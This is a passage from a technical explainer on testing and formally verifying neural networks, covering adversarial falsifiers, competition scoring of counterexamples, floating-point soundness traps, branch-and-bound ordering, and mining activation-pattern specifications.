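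- The first layer behind has one ReLU neuron for each inequality in the case. The neuron is zero if the inequality holds, and otherwise equals the amount by which it fails.
- The last layer has two outputs. The first is the sum of those neurons and the second is always zero.

The extended network predicts "no violation" as long as the sum is positive. When the sum is zero, every inequality in the case holds and the input is a counterexample. Suppose DroNet returns a probability of 0.3 and an angle of 8 degrees. For the case "above 5", the angle already satisfies its inequality, so its neuron is zero. The probability is 0.2 too high, so the sum is 0.2 and the attack has to lower the probability. Only the inequalities that still fail contribute to the sum, so the gradient depends only on them. The added layers create no flat regions until the search succeeds, though DroNet itself may have some.

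The construction works for any property built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or". It can also compare two networks by first joining them into one large network. Shriver and colleagues proved that the original property holds exactly when all the new ones do, so verifiers can use the rewritten problems too. A strict inequality such as "less than 5" has to become "at most the largest representable number below 5". Such a number exists in computer arithmetic but not among the real numbers.

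To test the approach, they compared five attacks and the fuzzer TensorFuzz with several verifiers, with a one-hour limit per problem. PGD restarted from new random points until it succeeded or time ran out, while the other attacks ran once. The table shows how many properties each group refuted on three of the benchmarks. The DAVE networks steer cars from camera images, and the MNIST networks recognise handwritten digits.

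| Networks | Properties | Refuted by verifiers | Refuted by falsifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | could not run | 10 |

The falsifiers' 82 refutations on DAVE included all 33 that the verifiers had found. The larger DAVE network has eight times as many neurons as the smaller one, but the attacks' median time to find a counterexample only rose from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. The one verifier that had succeeded on the small network ran out of memory on the large one.

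On ACAS Xu, by contrast, the verifiers did well, and one of them was often faster than the attacks. TensorFuzz was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu but found no violations on DAVE, whose inputs consist of 30,000 numbers. Shriver and colleagues suspected that DAVE's input space was too large to cover at random, which fits the arithmetic for random points. DeepFool was also erratic, refuting 44 properties of the small DAVE network and none of the large one, perhaps because they had left its settings at the defaults. No method was best in every case, so they recommended running several in parallel.

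The verifiers in this study date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones support many more kinds of network, so the gap in the table is out of date. Agate, a verifier that Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, still uses a similar rewriting but combines all the cases into a single network.

### Confirming the result

Running the final, saved input on the network again catches software errors introduced at any point between the search and the report. Agate finished last partly because of such an error. Just before the deadline, a bug was introduced into the code that converted its counterexamples into the required format, so the inputs it reported were not valid counterexamples.

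To confirm a counterexample, the tester first checks that the input lies in the region after any rounding. An attack may produce a brightness of 131.4 for a pixel that can only be stored as a whole number, and the violation may disappear at 131. The tester then runs the deployed network on the input, rather than the copy inside the falsifier or the extended network that DNNF built. Finally, the tester evaluates the output condition on the result and records the margin.

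The margin matters because two correct programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same network and input. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so the order of additions affects the sum. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A neuron may add thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the processor and the software library.

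*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. The organisers scored the competition twice, once accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly in their own environment, and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001.

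That tiny tolerance made two tools, NNV and nnenum, swap fifth and sixth place. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same, but 19 of NNV's 747 proofs were now scored as wrong answers, presumably because near misses counted as refutations. Under the lenient rule, a tool could prove a true property and still incur the 150-point penalty.

For example, in the toy network, y1 is at least y2 whenever x2 lies between −1 and 0. If the input is allowed to exceed its limits by 0.000001, the point (0, 0.000001) becomes admissible. Its margin is −0.0000002, so it appears to be a counterexample to this true property, but it only disproves a slightly stronger property, which also covers the extra inputs the tolerance allows.

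For 2026, the organisers treated inputs and outputs differently. The input had to satisfy its limits exactly. They then ran the network in one fixed software environment and sorted the results:

| Output in the reference run | Points for the tool | Overrules a proof by another tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the condition exactly | Full | Yes |
| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full | No |

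This seems a sensible compromise, since a tool should not be penalized for a rounding difference that its developers could not foresee, and a near miss should not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove the underlying problem. The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so the result in a borderline case may still depend on the environment they chose.

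A tester can often avoid borderline cases by continuing the search after the first violation. In the toy example, PGD reached (0, 0.01) with a margin of −0.002. One more step of 0.01 leads to (0.01, 0.01), where the margin is −0.004. Both margins are far larger in magnitude than the rounding errors in a network of this size. If a long search finds no margin lower than −0.0000001, the tester should report that margin, the input, and the machine that computed the margin.

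### When the network depends on the machine

In ordinary networks, rounding usually affects only outputs near a boundary, but somebody can design a network in which it affects far more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a small detector that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected the detector so that one of these results makes the network misclassify nearly every input.

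Two versions of the network were built, each designed to fail in one arithmetic format. The first had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The second had an accuracy of 0.11% in 64-bit and 98.11% in 32-bit. Each version was tested with the same weights and images in both formats.

Other versions were sensitive to the order of additions. For one, on the same graphics processor and with the same library, accuracy was 0.11% when images were processed one at a time and 98.11% when they were processed in batches of ten. The most subtle version never misbehaved in any of the eight tested environments, although some orders of addition would have made it do so.

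The search and the confirmation should both use the deployed configuration, including the same precision, library, processor type and even batch size, so that the tests include the effects of its rounding. A tester who searches in 64-bit arithmetic because it is more accurate, when the product runs in 32-bit arithmetic, is testing a different function. Even with the same configuration, parallel hardware may change the order of additions from one run to the next, so it is worth repeating a borderline input several times.

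Rounding is a harder problem for proofs than for counterexamples. Verifiers that account for rounding usually compute correct limits for the ideal network, which uses exact real numbers. The outputs of the network in actual use can fall outside those limits. Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts company that works with the Szeged researchers, give an example with the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³. Adding the two ones first gives exactly 2⁵³ + 2, and interval arithmetic in that order produces only that value. But a computer that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away each 1 as it is added and returns 2⁵³. A proof that the sum is at least 2⁵³ + 2 would be correct for exact arithmetic but wrong for that computer.

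Szász and colleagues tested a range of well-known verifiers on their networks, including an earlier method from the α,β-CROWN family. All of them missed the trap that reacts to precision and the subtlest trap that reacts to order. The researchers planted these traps on purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary networks contain them. But a malicious supplier could do the same, and a certificate for the ideal network would not reveal it.

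Researchers are trying to close the gap in two ways. One is to fix the order of operations and the precision in advance and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues proved that even simple interval arithmetic then gives valid bounds for the deployed network. The other is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical function. Cordeiro (2025) presents 912 such problems, written in C, on which eight general software verifiers were compared. The largest network among them has 170,000 parameters, while one image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million.

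## How is testing combined with a verifier, and when does it save time?

Searching for counterexamples before attempting a proof takes time on every candidate property, including the true ones, which have none. Whether the search saves time overall depends on how many candidates are false, how many of those it catches, and how long the verifier would have spent on the ones it catches.

### The pipelines of α,β-CROWN and NNV

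α,β-CROWN usually works in three stages, which Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial for control engineers:

1. PGD starts from a large batch of points in the input region and lowers the margin from each of them. If any point becomes a counterexample, the tool reports it and stops.
2. If PGD finds nothing, the tool attempts a proof with bound propagation alone, without splitting the problem. It stops if the bounds prove the property.
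3. If they do not, the tool starts branch and bound, reusing the limits it has just computed for the hidden neurons. It cuts the input box into smaller boxes, computes bounds for each, and runs a finer counterexample search inside each.

Candidates A and B would both end at stage 1. The true version of candidate A, restricted to inputs with x2 ≤ 0, would go through all three stages, because there are no counterexamples for PGD to find and bound propagation alone cannot prove it.

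The stage 3 searches can succeed where the stage 1 search failed, since a counterexample may be easier to find in a smaller box. Each box also gets its own starting points, so some searches begin close to violations that earlier searches missed.

To decide where to cut a box, α,β-CROWN can simply halve the longest side. An alternative that often works better uses the formula that bound propagation produces. For the true version of candidate A, the formula is

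margin ≥ 0.043 x1 − 0.052 x2 − 0.1

Both sides of this box have length 1, so moving x1 across its range changes the limit by 0.043, and moving x2 across its range changes it by 0.052. The tool cuts the side with the larger effect, which here is x2.

One pass of bound propagation takes about as long as one gradient computation, though tight bounds on the hidden neurons require more passes. A PGD search with hundreds of steps can therefore take longer than the quick proof attempt in stage 2. The search mainly saves the time that stage 3 would take. Li and colleagues note that users can also reorder the stages.

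NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs, according to the team's description in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. If none of them is a counterexample, NNV uses reachability analysis to compute a set containing every output the input region can produce. If this set contains no forbidden output, the property is true. NNV starts with a coarse set that is quick to compute, moves to a tighter one if the proof fails, and computes the exact set where that is feasible.

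With a fixed number of samples, it is easy to predict how long the test takes, but the samples will probably miss a violating region as small as candidate B's. NNV's exact analysis can later find a violation that the samples missed. It can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate the property, which gives an engineer more information than a single point does.

### Examining the most suspicious subproblems first

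When a verifier splits a problem into pieces, a counterexample in any piece refutes the whole property. If the property is false, the verifier saves time by starting with the piece most likely to contain a violation. If the property is true, the verifier has to prove every piece, so the order hardly matters.

Xingwu Guo and colleagues used this idea for image classifiers in 2021 and called it eager falsification. Their method treats each wrong label as a separate subproblem and starts with the labels most similar to the correct one. For a handwritten 4, the verifier might first check whether a small change can turn the answer into 9 and leave 0 until later. With ten classes there are nine subproblems. If exactly one contains a violation and all take equally long, checking them in random order finds the violation on the fifth attempt on average, so a verifier that always checked the right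 one first would be five times as fast.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, applied the same idea to splits on neurons. A plain branch-and-bound verifier handles subproblems in the order in which it created them. Their tool, Oliva, instead gives each open subproblem a score:

score = 0.5 × d/K + 0.5 × b/b_min

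Here d is the number of neurons whose state the verifier has fixed, K is the number of neurons in the network, b is the lowest margin that the bounds allow in this subproblem, and b_min is the most negative such value. Each part of the score suggests a possible violation. A very negative b means the simplified network violates the condition by a wide margin. A large d means the verifier has approximated fewer neurons, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect the real network.

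The greedy version of Oliva always follows the highest score. In a small example from the paper, it chooses between subproblems with b = −2 and b = −1.8. It splits the one with b = −2, which has the higher score, finds a real counterexample in one of the halves, and needs two fewer bound computations than the plain order. Because the score is only a guess, a greedy search can spend a long time in the wrong part of the problem. Another version of Oliva therefore picks some branches at random, and does so less often as the search goes on.

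Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 690 local-robustness problems, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. The networks classify MNIST digits or small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

| Verifier | Problems settled, out of 690 |
|---|---|
| Plain branch and bound | 276 |
| α,β-CROWN | 307 |
| NeuralSAT | 343 |
| Oliva with random choices | 510 |
| Oliva, greedy | 539 |

The greedy version of Oliva had a median speed-up of 2.2 over plain branch and bound. Its largest speed-up was 81, on a CIFAR-10 problem, and the largest for either version on MNIST was 25. But it took about 50 times as long as the plain method on one problem, so a bad order can make the search much slower. On properties that turned out to be true, Oliva was about as fast as the plain method, so it presumably settled most of the additional problems by refuting the property.

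These figures cover only hard problems. The researchers adjusted the size of each input region until plain branch and bound had to split the problem at least once, which removed the cases that a single pass of bound propagation could settle. The plain method also tested only points derived from its own bounds. The comparison doesn't rule out that a long PGD search at the start would have found many of the same counterexamples, perhaps with less computation.

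### Why a failed search cannot close a subproblem

A verifier that runs PGD in every subproblem cannot cross off a small box just because the search finds no violation there. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) explains that a failed attack gives no guarantee about the inputs it did not try. On candidate B, for example, PGD with a small step stalled close to a violation. A verifier that crossed off the box at that point would report a false property as proved, so it would be unsound.

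A failed PGD search also gives the verifier little help with its next step, because it ends at an input where the property holds and doesn't show where the bounds are too loose. Failed bound propagation is more informative because it always yields a point at which the bounds allow a violation. The verifier can find this point without a search. The lower bound on the margin is a linear function of the inputs, so its minimum is at a corner of the input box, where every input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

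For the true version of candidate A, this rule gives x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, where the formula equals −0.1. The verifier then runs the real network on that point. A negative margin would refute the property, so each failed proof attempt also provides a test that takes almost no computation. Here the real margin is 0 and the property holds, so (0, 0) is a spurious counterexample.

Li, Song and Li use spurious counterexamples to choose which neuron to split next. For every undecided neuron, their method, DRG-BaB, measures how far the neuron's straight-line approximation lies above its real value at the spurious counterexample. It multiplies this error by the neuron's influence on the bound and splits the neuron with the highest product. The method counts only errors from the upper of a neuron's two lines, which the verifier cannot tilt. Errors from the lower line don't need a split, because the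 verifier can reduce them by tilting that line.

Suppose two neurons have the same influence, but one's input ranges from −2 to 18 and the other's from −4 to 4. If their inputs at the spurious counterexample that blocked the proof are 8 and 0, their errors there are 1 and 2. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes twice as much error at that point, although a rule based on range width would split the first.

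In the toy network, the error at (0, 0) is 0.1, the gap between the bound of −0.1 and the real margin of 0. Neuron N22 accounts for 0.095 of it and N12 for 0.005, so DRG-BaB would split N22. That is the better choice if the verifier reuses the neuron limits it computed at the start, which saves time. The proof then takes two splits beginning with N22 and three beginning with N12. If the verifier recomputes the limits after each split, one split on N12 is enough, while beginning with N22 still takes two. N22 has a large error only because the loose limit on N12 makes it look as if N22 could switch on.

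The researchers built the method into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, an established rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bounds over the whole subproblem.

| Network | Mean time, BaBSR | Mean time, DRG-BaB | DRG-BaB at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.8 s | 7.1 s | 98% of problems |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.2 s | 30.9 s | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.7 s | 29.4 s | 82% |
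| MNIST ConvBig | 8.5 s | 9.6 s | 44% |

On the Wide network, the new rule was usually faster, but it was so slow on a few hard problems that its mean time was higher. On ConvBig, PGD or a single pass of bound propagation could settle most problems, which left few splits for the new rule to improve. Even on the Deep network, where the mean number of subproblems fell from 1,699 to 8, the mean time fell by only about a quarter.

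In another experiment, Li, Song and Li measured each neuron's influence with the real network's gradient instead of the coefficients from bound propagation. On the Deep network, the mean time rose from 7.1 to 212 seconds. The real gradient is zero for any neuron that is off at the chosen point, even if that neuron's approximation loosens the bound. Gradients that help find counterexamples can therefore be a poor guide to completing a proof.

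### Explanations that need hundreds of queries

Quick tests matter more when one task requires many calls to the verifier. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) studied one such task, finding verified explanations of a classifier's answers. A verified explanation is a set of pixels such that, as long as they keep their values, no small change to the other pixels can alter the answer.

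The basic method goes through the image one pixel at a time and keeps a set of free pixels, which may vary. For each pixel, the verifier checks whether the network's answer stays the same if that pixel varies along with the free ones. The pixel becomes free if the verifier proves this, and becomes part of the explanation if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. A handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, so a single image can require hundreds of verifier queries. Some versions reduce the number of queries by trying to free whole groups of pixels at once.

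The tool built by De Palma and colleagues, FaVeX, handles each query with a series of increasingly expensive steps:

1. It runs ten steps of PGD from one random point.
2. If that fails, it takes the point where the previous query's search came closest to changing the answer. From there it runs 128 short searches in parallel, varying only the newly added pixels.
3. If those fail too, it starts branch and bound, which includes repeated attacks of 500 steps each.

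Step 2 works because consecutive queries are almost identical. If an image was close to changing class before the new pixel could vary, changing that pixel may be enough to change the class.

FaVeX also groups pixels more efficiently and reuses splits from earlier queries. With all these changes, it was up to 13 times as fast as an earlier method on networks with 20 hidden neurons, and up to 16 times as fast on networks with 100. To measure the effect of step 2 separately, De Palma and colleagues added it to a version that already reused splits. The table shows the average time per explanation before and after. The small network has 100 hidden neurons. On CIFAR-10 images, the medium one has about 25,000 and the large one about 230,000.

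| Images | Network | Without step 2 | With step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Small | 275 s | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 111 s | 25 s |
| MNIST | Medium | 1,041 s | 728 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Medium | 1,374 s | 1,334 s |
| MNIST | Large | 9,116 s | 5,407 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 8,231 s | 8,305 s |

The number of counterexamples helps explain the differences. On the large MNIST network, step 2 raised the average from 151 to 196 per image, and each additional counterexample could save a long proof attempt. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the average rose only from 467 to 468, so the additional searches took time and found almost no new counterexamples. The results for the large networks come from only three images each, compared with 100 for the small ones.

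Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly measuring what a quick search saves. But every version in the table began with ten steps of PGD, so it measures the value of another quick search after PGD has failed, not the value of PGD itself. Zhang and colleagues compared orders of subproblems, and Li, Song and Li compared splitting rules, so their results don't measure the value of PGD either. A direct test would run the same verifier on the same candidates with and without the initial search.

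The definition of an explanation also affected how many counterexamples FaVeX found. Under the standard definition, the verifier spent more than seven hours per image on the large CIFAR-10 network and found no counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues then changed the definition so that pixels on which the verifier had timed out could also vary in later queries. The larger regions contained violations that were easier to find, and FaVeX found an average of 467 counterexamples per image in less than two hours.

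### When a test pays for itself

A simple calculation gives the conditions under which testing first saves time. Suppose that a test takes t seconds and that a share p of the candidates is false. The test refutes a false candidate with probability r, and each refutation saves T seconds of verifier time. The test costs t on every candidate and saves T on a share p·r of them, so the average saving per candidate is

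p·r·T − t

Testing first saves time when t is less than p·r·T.

For example, suppose testing a candidate takes 2 seconds (t), verifying it takes 100 seconds (T), 42% of candidates are false (p), and the test catches 90% of the false ones (r). Testing first then saves an average of 0.42 × 0.9 × 100 − 2, or about 36 seconds per candidate, which is about ten hours for 1,000 candidates. The test breaks even when p equals t/(r·T), which is 2/90, or about 2.2%.

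| Share of false candidates | Average saving per candidate |
|---|---|
| 42% | 35.8 s |
| 10% | 7.0 s |
| 2.2% | about 0 |
| 1% | −1.1 s |

When the verifier is much slower than the test, testing can save far more time than it can waste. Even if every candidate is true, a 2-second test adds only 2 seconds per candidate. But if the verifier needs only 1 second per candidate, the same test cannot save time, however many candidates are false.

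The right value of T depends on the task. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, collected 680 queries from the training of a certificate function for a docking spacecraft. Such a function has properties that, if they hold, prove a controlled system is safe or stable. The verifier, Marabou, settled 189 queries within its first attempt of 5 seconds. It had to split the input region for the other 491, which took 84 seconds on average. A tester can't know in advance which queries will be hard, so T should be the average over all 680, about 61 seconds. With a 2-second test and r = 0.9, the break-even share is about 3.6%.

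Faster verifiers raise this threshold. Elsaleh and colleagues modified Marabou to store combinations of neuron states that it had already ruled out and skip them in later, narrower queries. This reduced the average time for the 491 hard queries from 84 to 44 seconds. Over all 680 queries, the average falls to about 32 seconds and the break-even share rises to about 7%. A test that saved time with a slower verifier may therefore waste time with a faster one, unless the test has become faster too.

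T should be the time the verifier would have spent on the false candidates that the test catches, so an average over all queries is still only an approximation. Those candidates may be easy ones that a verifier with its own counterexample search might have refuted within seconds, in which case T is small. The verifier might instead have run until its time limit, often several minutes, and returned "unknown". T is then the whole limit, and the formula understates the benefit because it counts the time saved but not the answer the verifier would have missed.

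The same calculation shows why a second test is harder to justify when the first has failed to refute a candidate. Of 100 candidates in the example, 42 are false and the first test refutes about 38 of them. That leaves about 62 candidates, of which about 4, or 7%, are false. Another 2-second test must refute at least 30% of those false candidates to break even, even though the first test missed them all. A different kind of test is more likely to refute them than a repeat of the first. This fits the results for FaVeX, where the additional search saved a lot of time on some networks and none on others.

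A quick proof attempt can also come before the counterexample search. Suppose the search takes 2 seconds per candidate and refutes 38% of them, while one pass of bound propagation takes 0.5 seconds and proves 30%. If the search comes first, the two stages take an average of 2 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 2.31 seconds per candidate. If bound propagation comes first, they take 0.5 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.90 seconds. In general, the stage that proves or refutes more candidates per second should come first. The difference is usually small compared with the time branch and bound takes, which may be why α,β-CROWN can begin with PGD without losing much time.

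### What share of candidates is false?

The 42% in the example comes from the 2025 competition. In the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that most teams voted for, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances and found 1,082 of them violated. This is not the rate at which properties of neural networks are false in general.

The share of properties that are false depends first on the people who proposed the benchmarks, because they chose the networks, the properties and the sizes of the input regions. A larger region makes a violation more likely. The share therefore varies widely between benchmarks. In the 2026 competition, the best tools refuted 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances (25%), according to the report by Ladner and colleagues. In the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, half the properties are false by design. The figure of 42% also leaves out every instance that α,β-CROWN could not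 settle.

Some benchmark proposers remove the easy cases. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, for which the proposers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each image. They discarded images for which PGD found a counterexample or a simple bound-propagation method produced a proof. In a benchmark on electrical power grids, the proposers adjusted the input regions and the permitted error until a simple PGD search no longer found violations easily. Both benchmarks belong to the competition's extended track, so they did not affect the 42%.

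This kind of filtering makes a benchmark better for comparing verifiers but worse for judging a test. Most of the remaining properties are true, and PGD has already failed on the false ones, so both p and r are low. Running PGD first on these properties will almost always waste time, even if it would have saved hours on the unfiltered images.

The success of tools that begin with PGD does not prove that the search saves time. The 2025 competition gave no bonus for speed, so a tool earned the same points for an answer after 1 second as for one just before the time limit. A team could add a search of a few seconds at almost no risk, and one additional counterexample would make it worthwhile.

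Outside competitions, p depends mostly on where the candidates come from. The ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score is false for 43 of the 45 networks, so almost any test would save time. By contrast, ESC/Java proved 96% of the invariants that had survived Daikon's test runs. At most about 4% could therefore be refuted, and more tests of the same kind would refute few of those.

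The formula uses only the product of p and r, which is the share of candidates that the test refutes. A team can measure this share by running the test on the first hundred or so candidates, without estimating p and r separately. If the test refutes 5 of 100 candidates and each refutation saves 100 seconds, the test saves time overall as long as it takes less than 5 seconds per candidate.

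## How are candidate properties drawn from data, tested and then proved?

Programs often generate candidate properties for neural networks, because people find them hard to write. For example, nobody can define exactly which grids of pixels show a handwritten 1. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing such a definition is no easier than programming a digit recogniser by hand. Most verification work instead checks local robustness around stored images, but in their study the boxes around the training images contained none of the test images.

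Several research groups therefore use a program to look for regularities in how a network behaves on data, much as Daikon does for ordinary software. This makes testing harder, because a rule chosen for fitting the data has already passed every test on that data, so only new inputs can show that it is false.

### Rules about neurons

Prophecy, which Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this answer". The list of neuron states is called an activation pattern, and the property's input region is the set of all inputs that produce that pattern. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to features such as strokes or shapes, so two inputs can share a pattern even if their pixels differ widely.

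Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that carries out the whole procedure:

1. Run the network on many inputs. For each one, record the neuron states in a chosen layer and whether the output meets the condition.
2. Train a decision tree on these records. Each branching point asks about one neuron, which the learning algorithm chooses because it separates passes from failures well.
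3. Turn each path through the tree into a pattern, and discard the pattern if any recorded input follows it but fails the condition. The remaining patterns are pure.
4. Measure each rule's precision on held-out data, meaning inputs that the tree never saw. Precision is the share of inputs following the pattern that meet the condition.
5. Send the rule with the most support, meaning the most training inputs that follow its pattern, to the verifier Marabou.

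The 2019 paper illustrates the idea on the toy network, with the condition that y1 is greater than y2:

| Input | N11 | N12 | y1 greater than y2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The tree in the paper yields the pattern "N11 on, N12 off", which two inputs support. With N12 at zero, the input to N21 is 0.5 N11, which is positive because N11 is on. The input to N22 is −0.5 N11, which is negative, so N22 is off. Therefore y1 = 0.5 N11 and y2 = −0.5 N11, which proves that y1 is greater than y2 for every input that matches the pattern.

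The five records support a shorter pattern, "N12 off", equally well. Both recorded inputs with N12 off satisfy the condition, so this pattern is also pure, but the rule it gives is false. At (−1, 0), every neuron is off and both scores are zero, which violates the condition. Half of all inputs with N12 off violate it, but the five records happen to include none of them.

In a disc around the origin, the true rule covers only about 57% of the inputs for which y1 is greater than y2. It misses (1, 0), for example. A pattern in the next layer, "N21 on, N22 off", is also true and covers all of these inputs, but it is almost a restatement of how the network computes its two scores. Patterns close to the output cover many inputs but explain little, while patterns close to the input may each cover only a few examples.

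### What the verifier found

When a proof fails, both versions of Prophecy narrow the rule and try again. The 2019 version first adds neurons that had the same state for all supporting inputs. If the proof still fails, it fixes the whole layer to the states produced by one supporting input. If that proof also fails, it discards the rule.

The 2025 tool draws two boxes around the supporting inputs, one for the input values and one for the neuron values in the chosen layer. Marabou then searches for a violation inside both. If the proof fails, the tool fixes the neuron values to those of a single supporting input. If that also fails, it fixes the input itself. This last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one input, whose output is already known. Even a proof on the first attempt covers less than the mined rule, since inputs outside the boxes can also produce the pattern.

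The tool paper gives three example rules for an MNIST network, all with 100% precision on the training images. A rule's recall is the share of the relevant images it covers.

| Conclusion of the rule | Supporting training images | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network correctly answers 2 | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| The network correctly answers 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
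| The network answers wrongly | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds on the first attempt. For the rule for 2, it proved that the network never outputs 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 inside the boxes, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

The held-out failures of the rule for 2 would have been worth examining before that attempt. Each was an image that followed the pattern but was not a correctly recognised 2. If the network answered with another digit, the image refutes the rule as a statement about the network. If the network answered 2 but the image showed something else, the image does not refute the property that Marabou checks, which concerns only the network's answer. A verifier cannot check whether an answer is correct on images that nobody has labelled.

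In the 2019 experiments on ACAS Xu, the trees for five layers of one network produced about 45,000 patterns from 384,221 inputs. Many of these patterns covered few inputs. At layer 5, for example, the 776 patterns that led to "weak left" covered 3,742 inputs in total, an average of fewer than five each.

Gopinath and colleagues tried to verify a layer pattern that predicts "clear of conflict" and has more than 109,000 supporting inputs. The verifier proved it within five minutes, but only after they had narrowed it twice, to a pattern that fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. They also split the original pattern by the states of all the earlier neurons. This gave 3,600 narrower properties, and the verifier proved each one in about a minute. Together, these properties covered 5,532 inputs, about 5% of those that supported the original pattern. Other patterns with high support remained unproved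 after 12 hours.

On an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, some checks produced counterexamples. The paper lists 22 patterns that fix every neuron up to some layer, and ten of them were supported by 12 or fewer of the 60,000 images. Neither Prophecy paper reports how many rules in total were proved, were refuted or timed out, so the share of rules that fit the data perfectly and are also true remains unknown.

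Proved patterns can make other proofs faster. One ACAS Xu property took 31 minutes to verify directly. The researchers instead proved in two minutes that every input in the property's region produces the narrowed layer 5 pattern, and in five minutes that this pattern leads to "clear of conflict".

### One pattern for a whole class

Geng and colleagues wanted a single pattern for each digit, drawn from all the hidden layers. For the digit 1, they ran the network on the training images of 1 and kept every neuron that was on for at least a share δ of them, or off for at least that share. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only neurons that are always on or always off for those images. A lower δ admits more neurons, and fewer images follow the pattern because each added neuron is another condition to meet.

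The MNIST test set contains 1,135 images of the digit 1. The network in this experiment has four layers of 256 neurons.

| δ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Other digits that follow it | Does the pattern guarantee the answer 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | No, Marabou found counterexamples |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | Yes, Marabou proved it |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | Yes, since the region is smaller |
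| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | Yes, since the region is smaller |

The proof at δ = 0.99 covers every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any stored image. This includes 84% of the test images of 1, compared with 0% for the boxes.

At δ = 1, each digit's pattern fits all of that digit's training images, but at most one of the ten rules can be true. For any two digits, the researchers could construct an input that follows both patterns. The network gives that input only one answer, so at least one of the two rules must be false. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that no input follows two digits' patterns. Some pairs did not need the verifier, because one pattern required a neuron to be on and the other required it to be off.

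The method did less well on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where no pattern existed at δ = 1. Geng and colleagues took seven images with known counterexamples nearby and checked whether any nearby input that followed the pattern could change the network's answer to one particular wrong class. When each input number could change by 0.012, Marabou ruled out the wrong class for four images at δ = 0.99 and six at δ = 0.9. When each could change by 0.12, it ruled out the wrong class for none at δ = 0.99 and three at δ = 0.9. The network was the same throughout, and more images were verified at δ = 0.9 because the narrower patterns excluded more of the inputs on which it fails. Someone who relies on such a proof still needs to know what happens to the excluded inputs.

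### Removing unnecessary neurons

A pattern with hundreds of neurons probably contains many that the proof does not need. Removing them enlarges the region and lets the same proof cover more images. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, compare three ways to do this:

- Coarsen removes one neuron at a time and calls the verifier. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, it puts the neuron back.
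- StochCoarsen removes a random batch of neurons and keeps the smaller pattern if the verifier proves it.
- OptAdvPrune first runs attacks such as PGD to find inputs that the network misclassifies. It keeps the neurons whose states on those inputs differ from the pattern, and calls the verifier only at the end.

Coarsen needs only one pass through the neurons, because if removing a neuron lets in a counterexample, removing more neurons later cannot exclude it.

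OptAdvPrune uses the fact that a true pattern must exclude every misclassified input. Suppose a pattern requires neurons 1, 2 and 4 to be on, and an attack finds a misclassified input with neuron 1 on and neurons 2 and 4 off. The pattern must keep its condition on neuron 2 or neuron 4, because dropping both would admit that input. The method cannot determine which condition is necessary, so it keeps both.

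The table below shows the results for the digit 0 on the same MNIST network. The last column is the number of calls multiplied by the five-minute limit.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of 0 covered | Longest possible verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% | 5 minutes |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% | 63 hours |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% | 2.8 hours |
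| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% | 1.3 hours |

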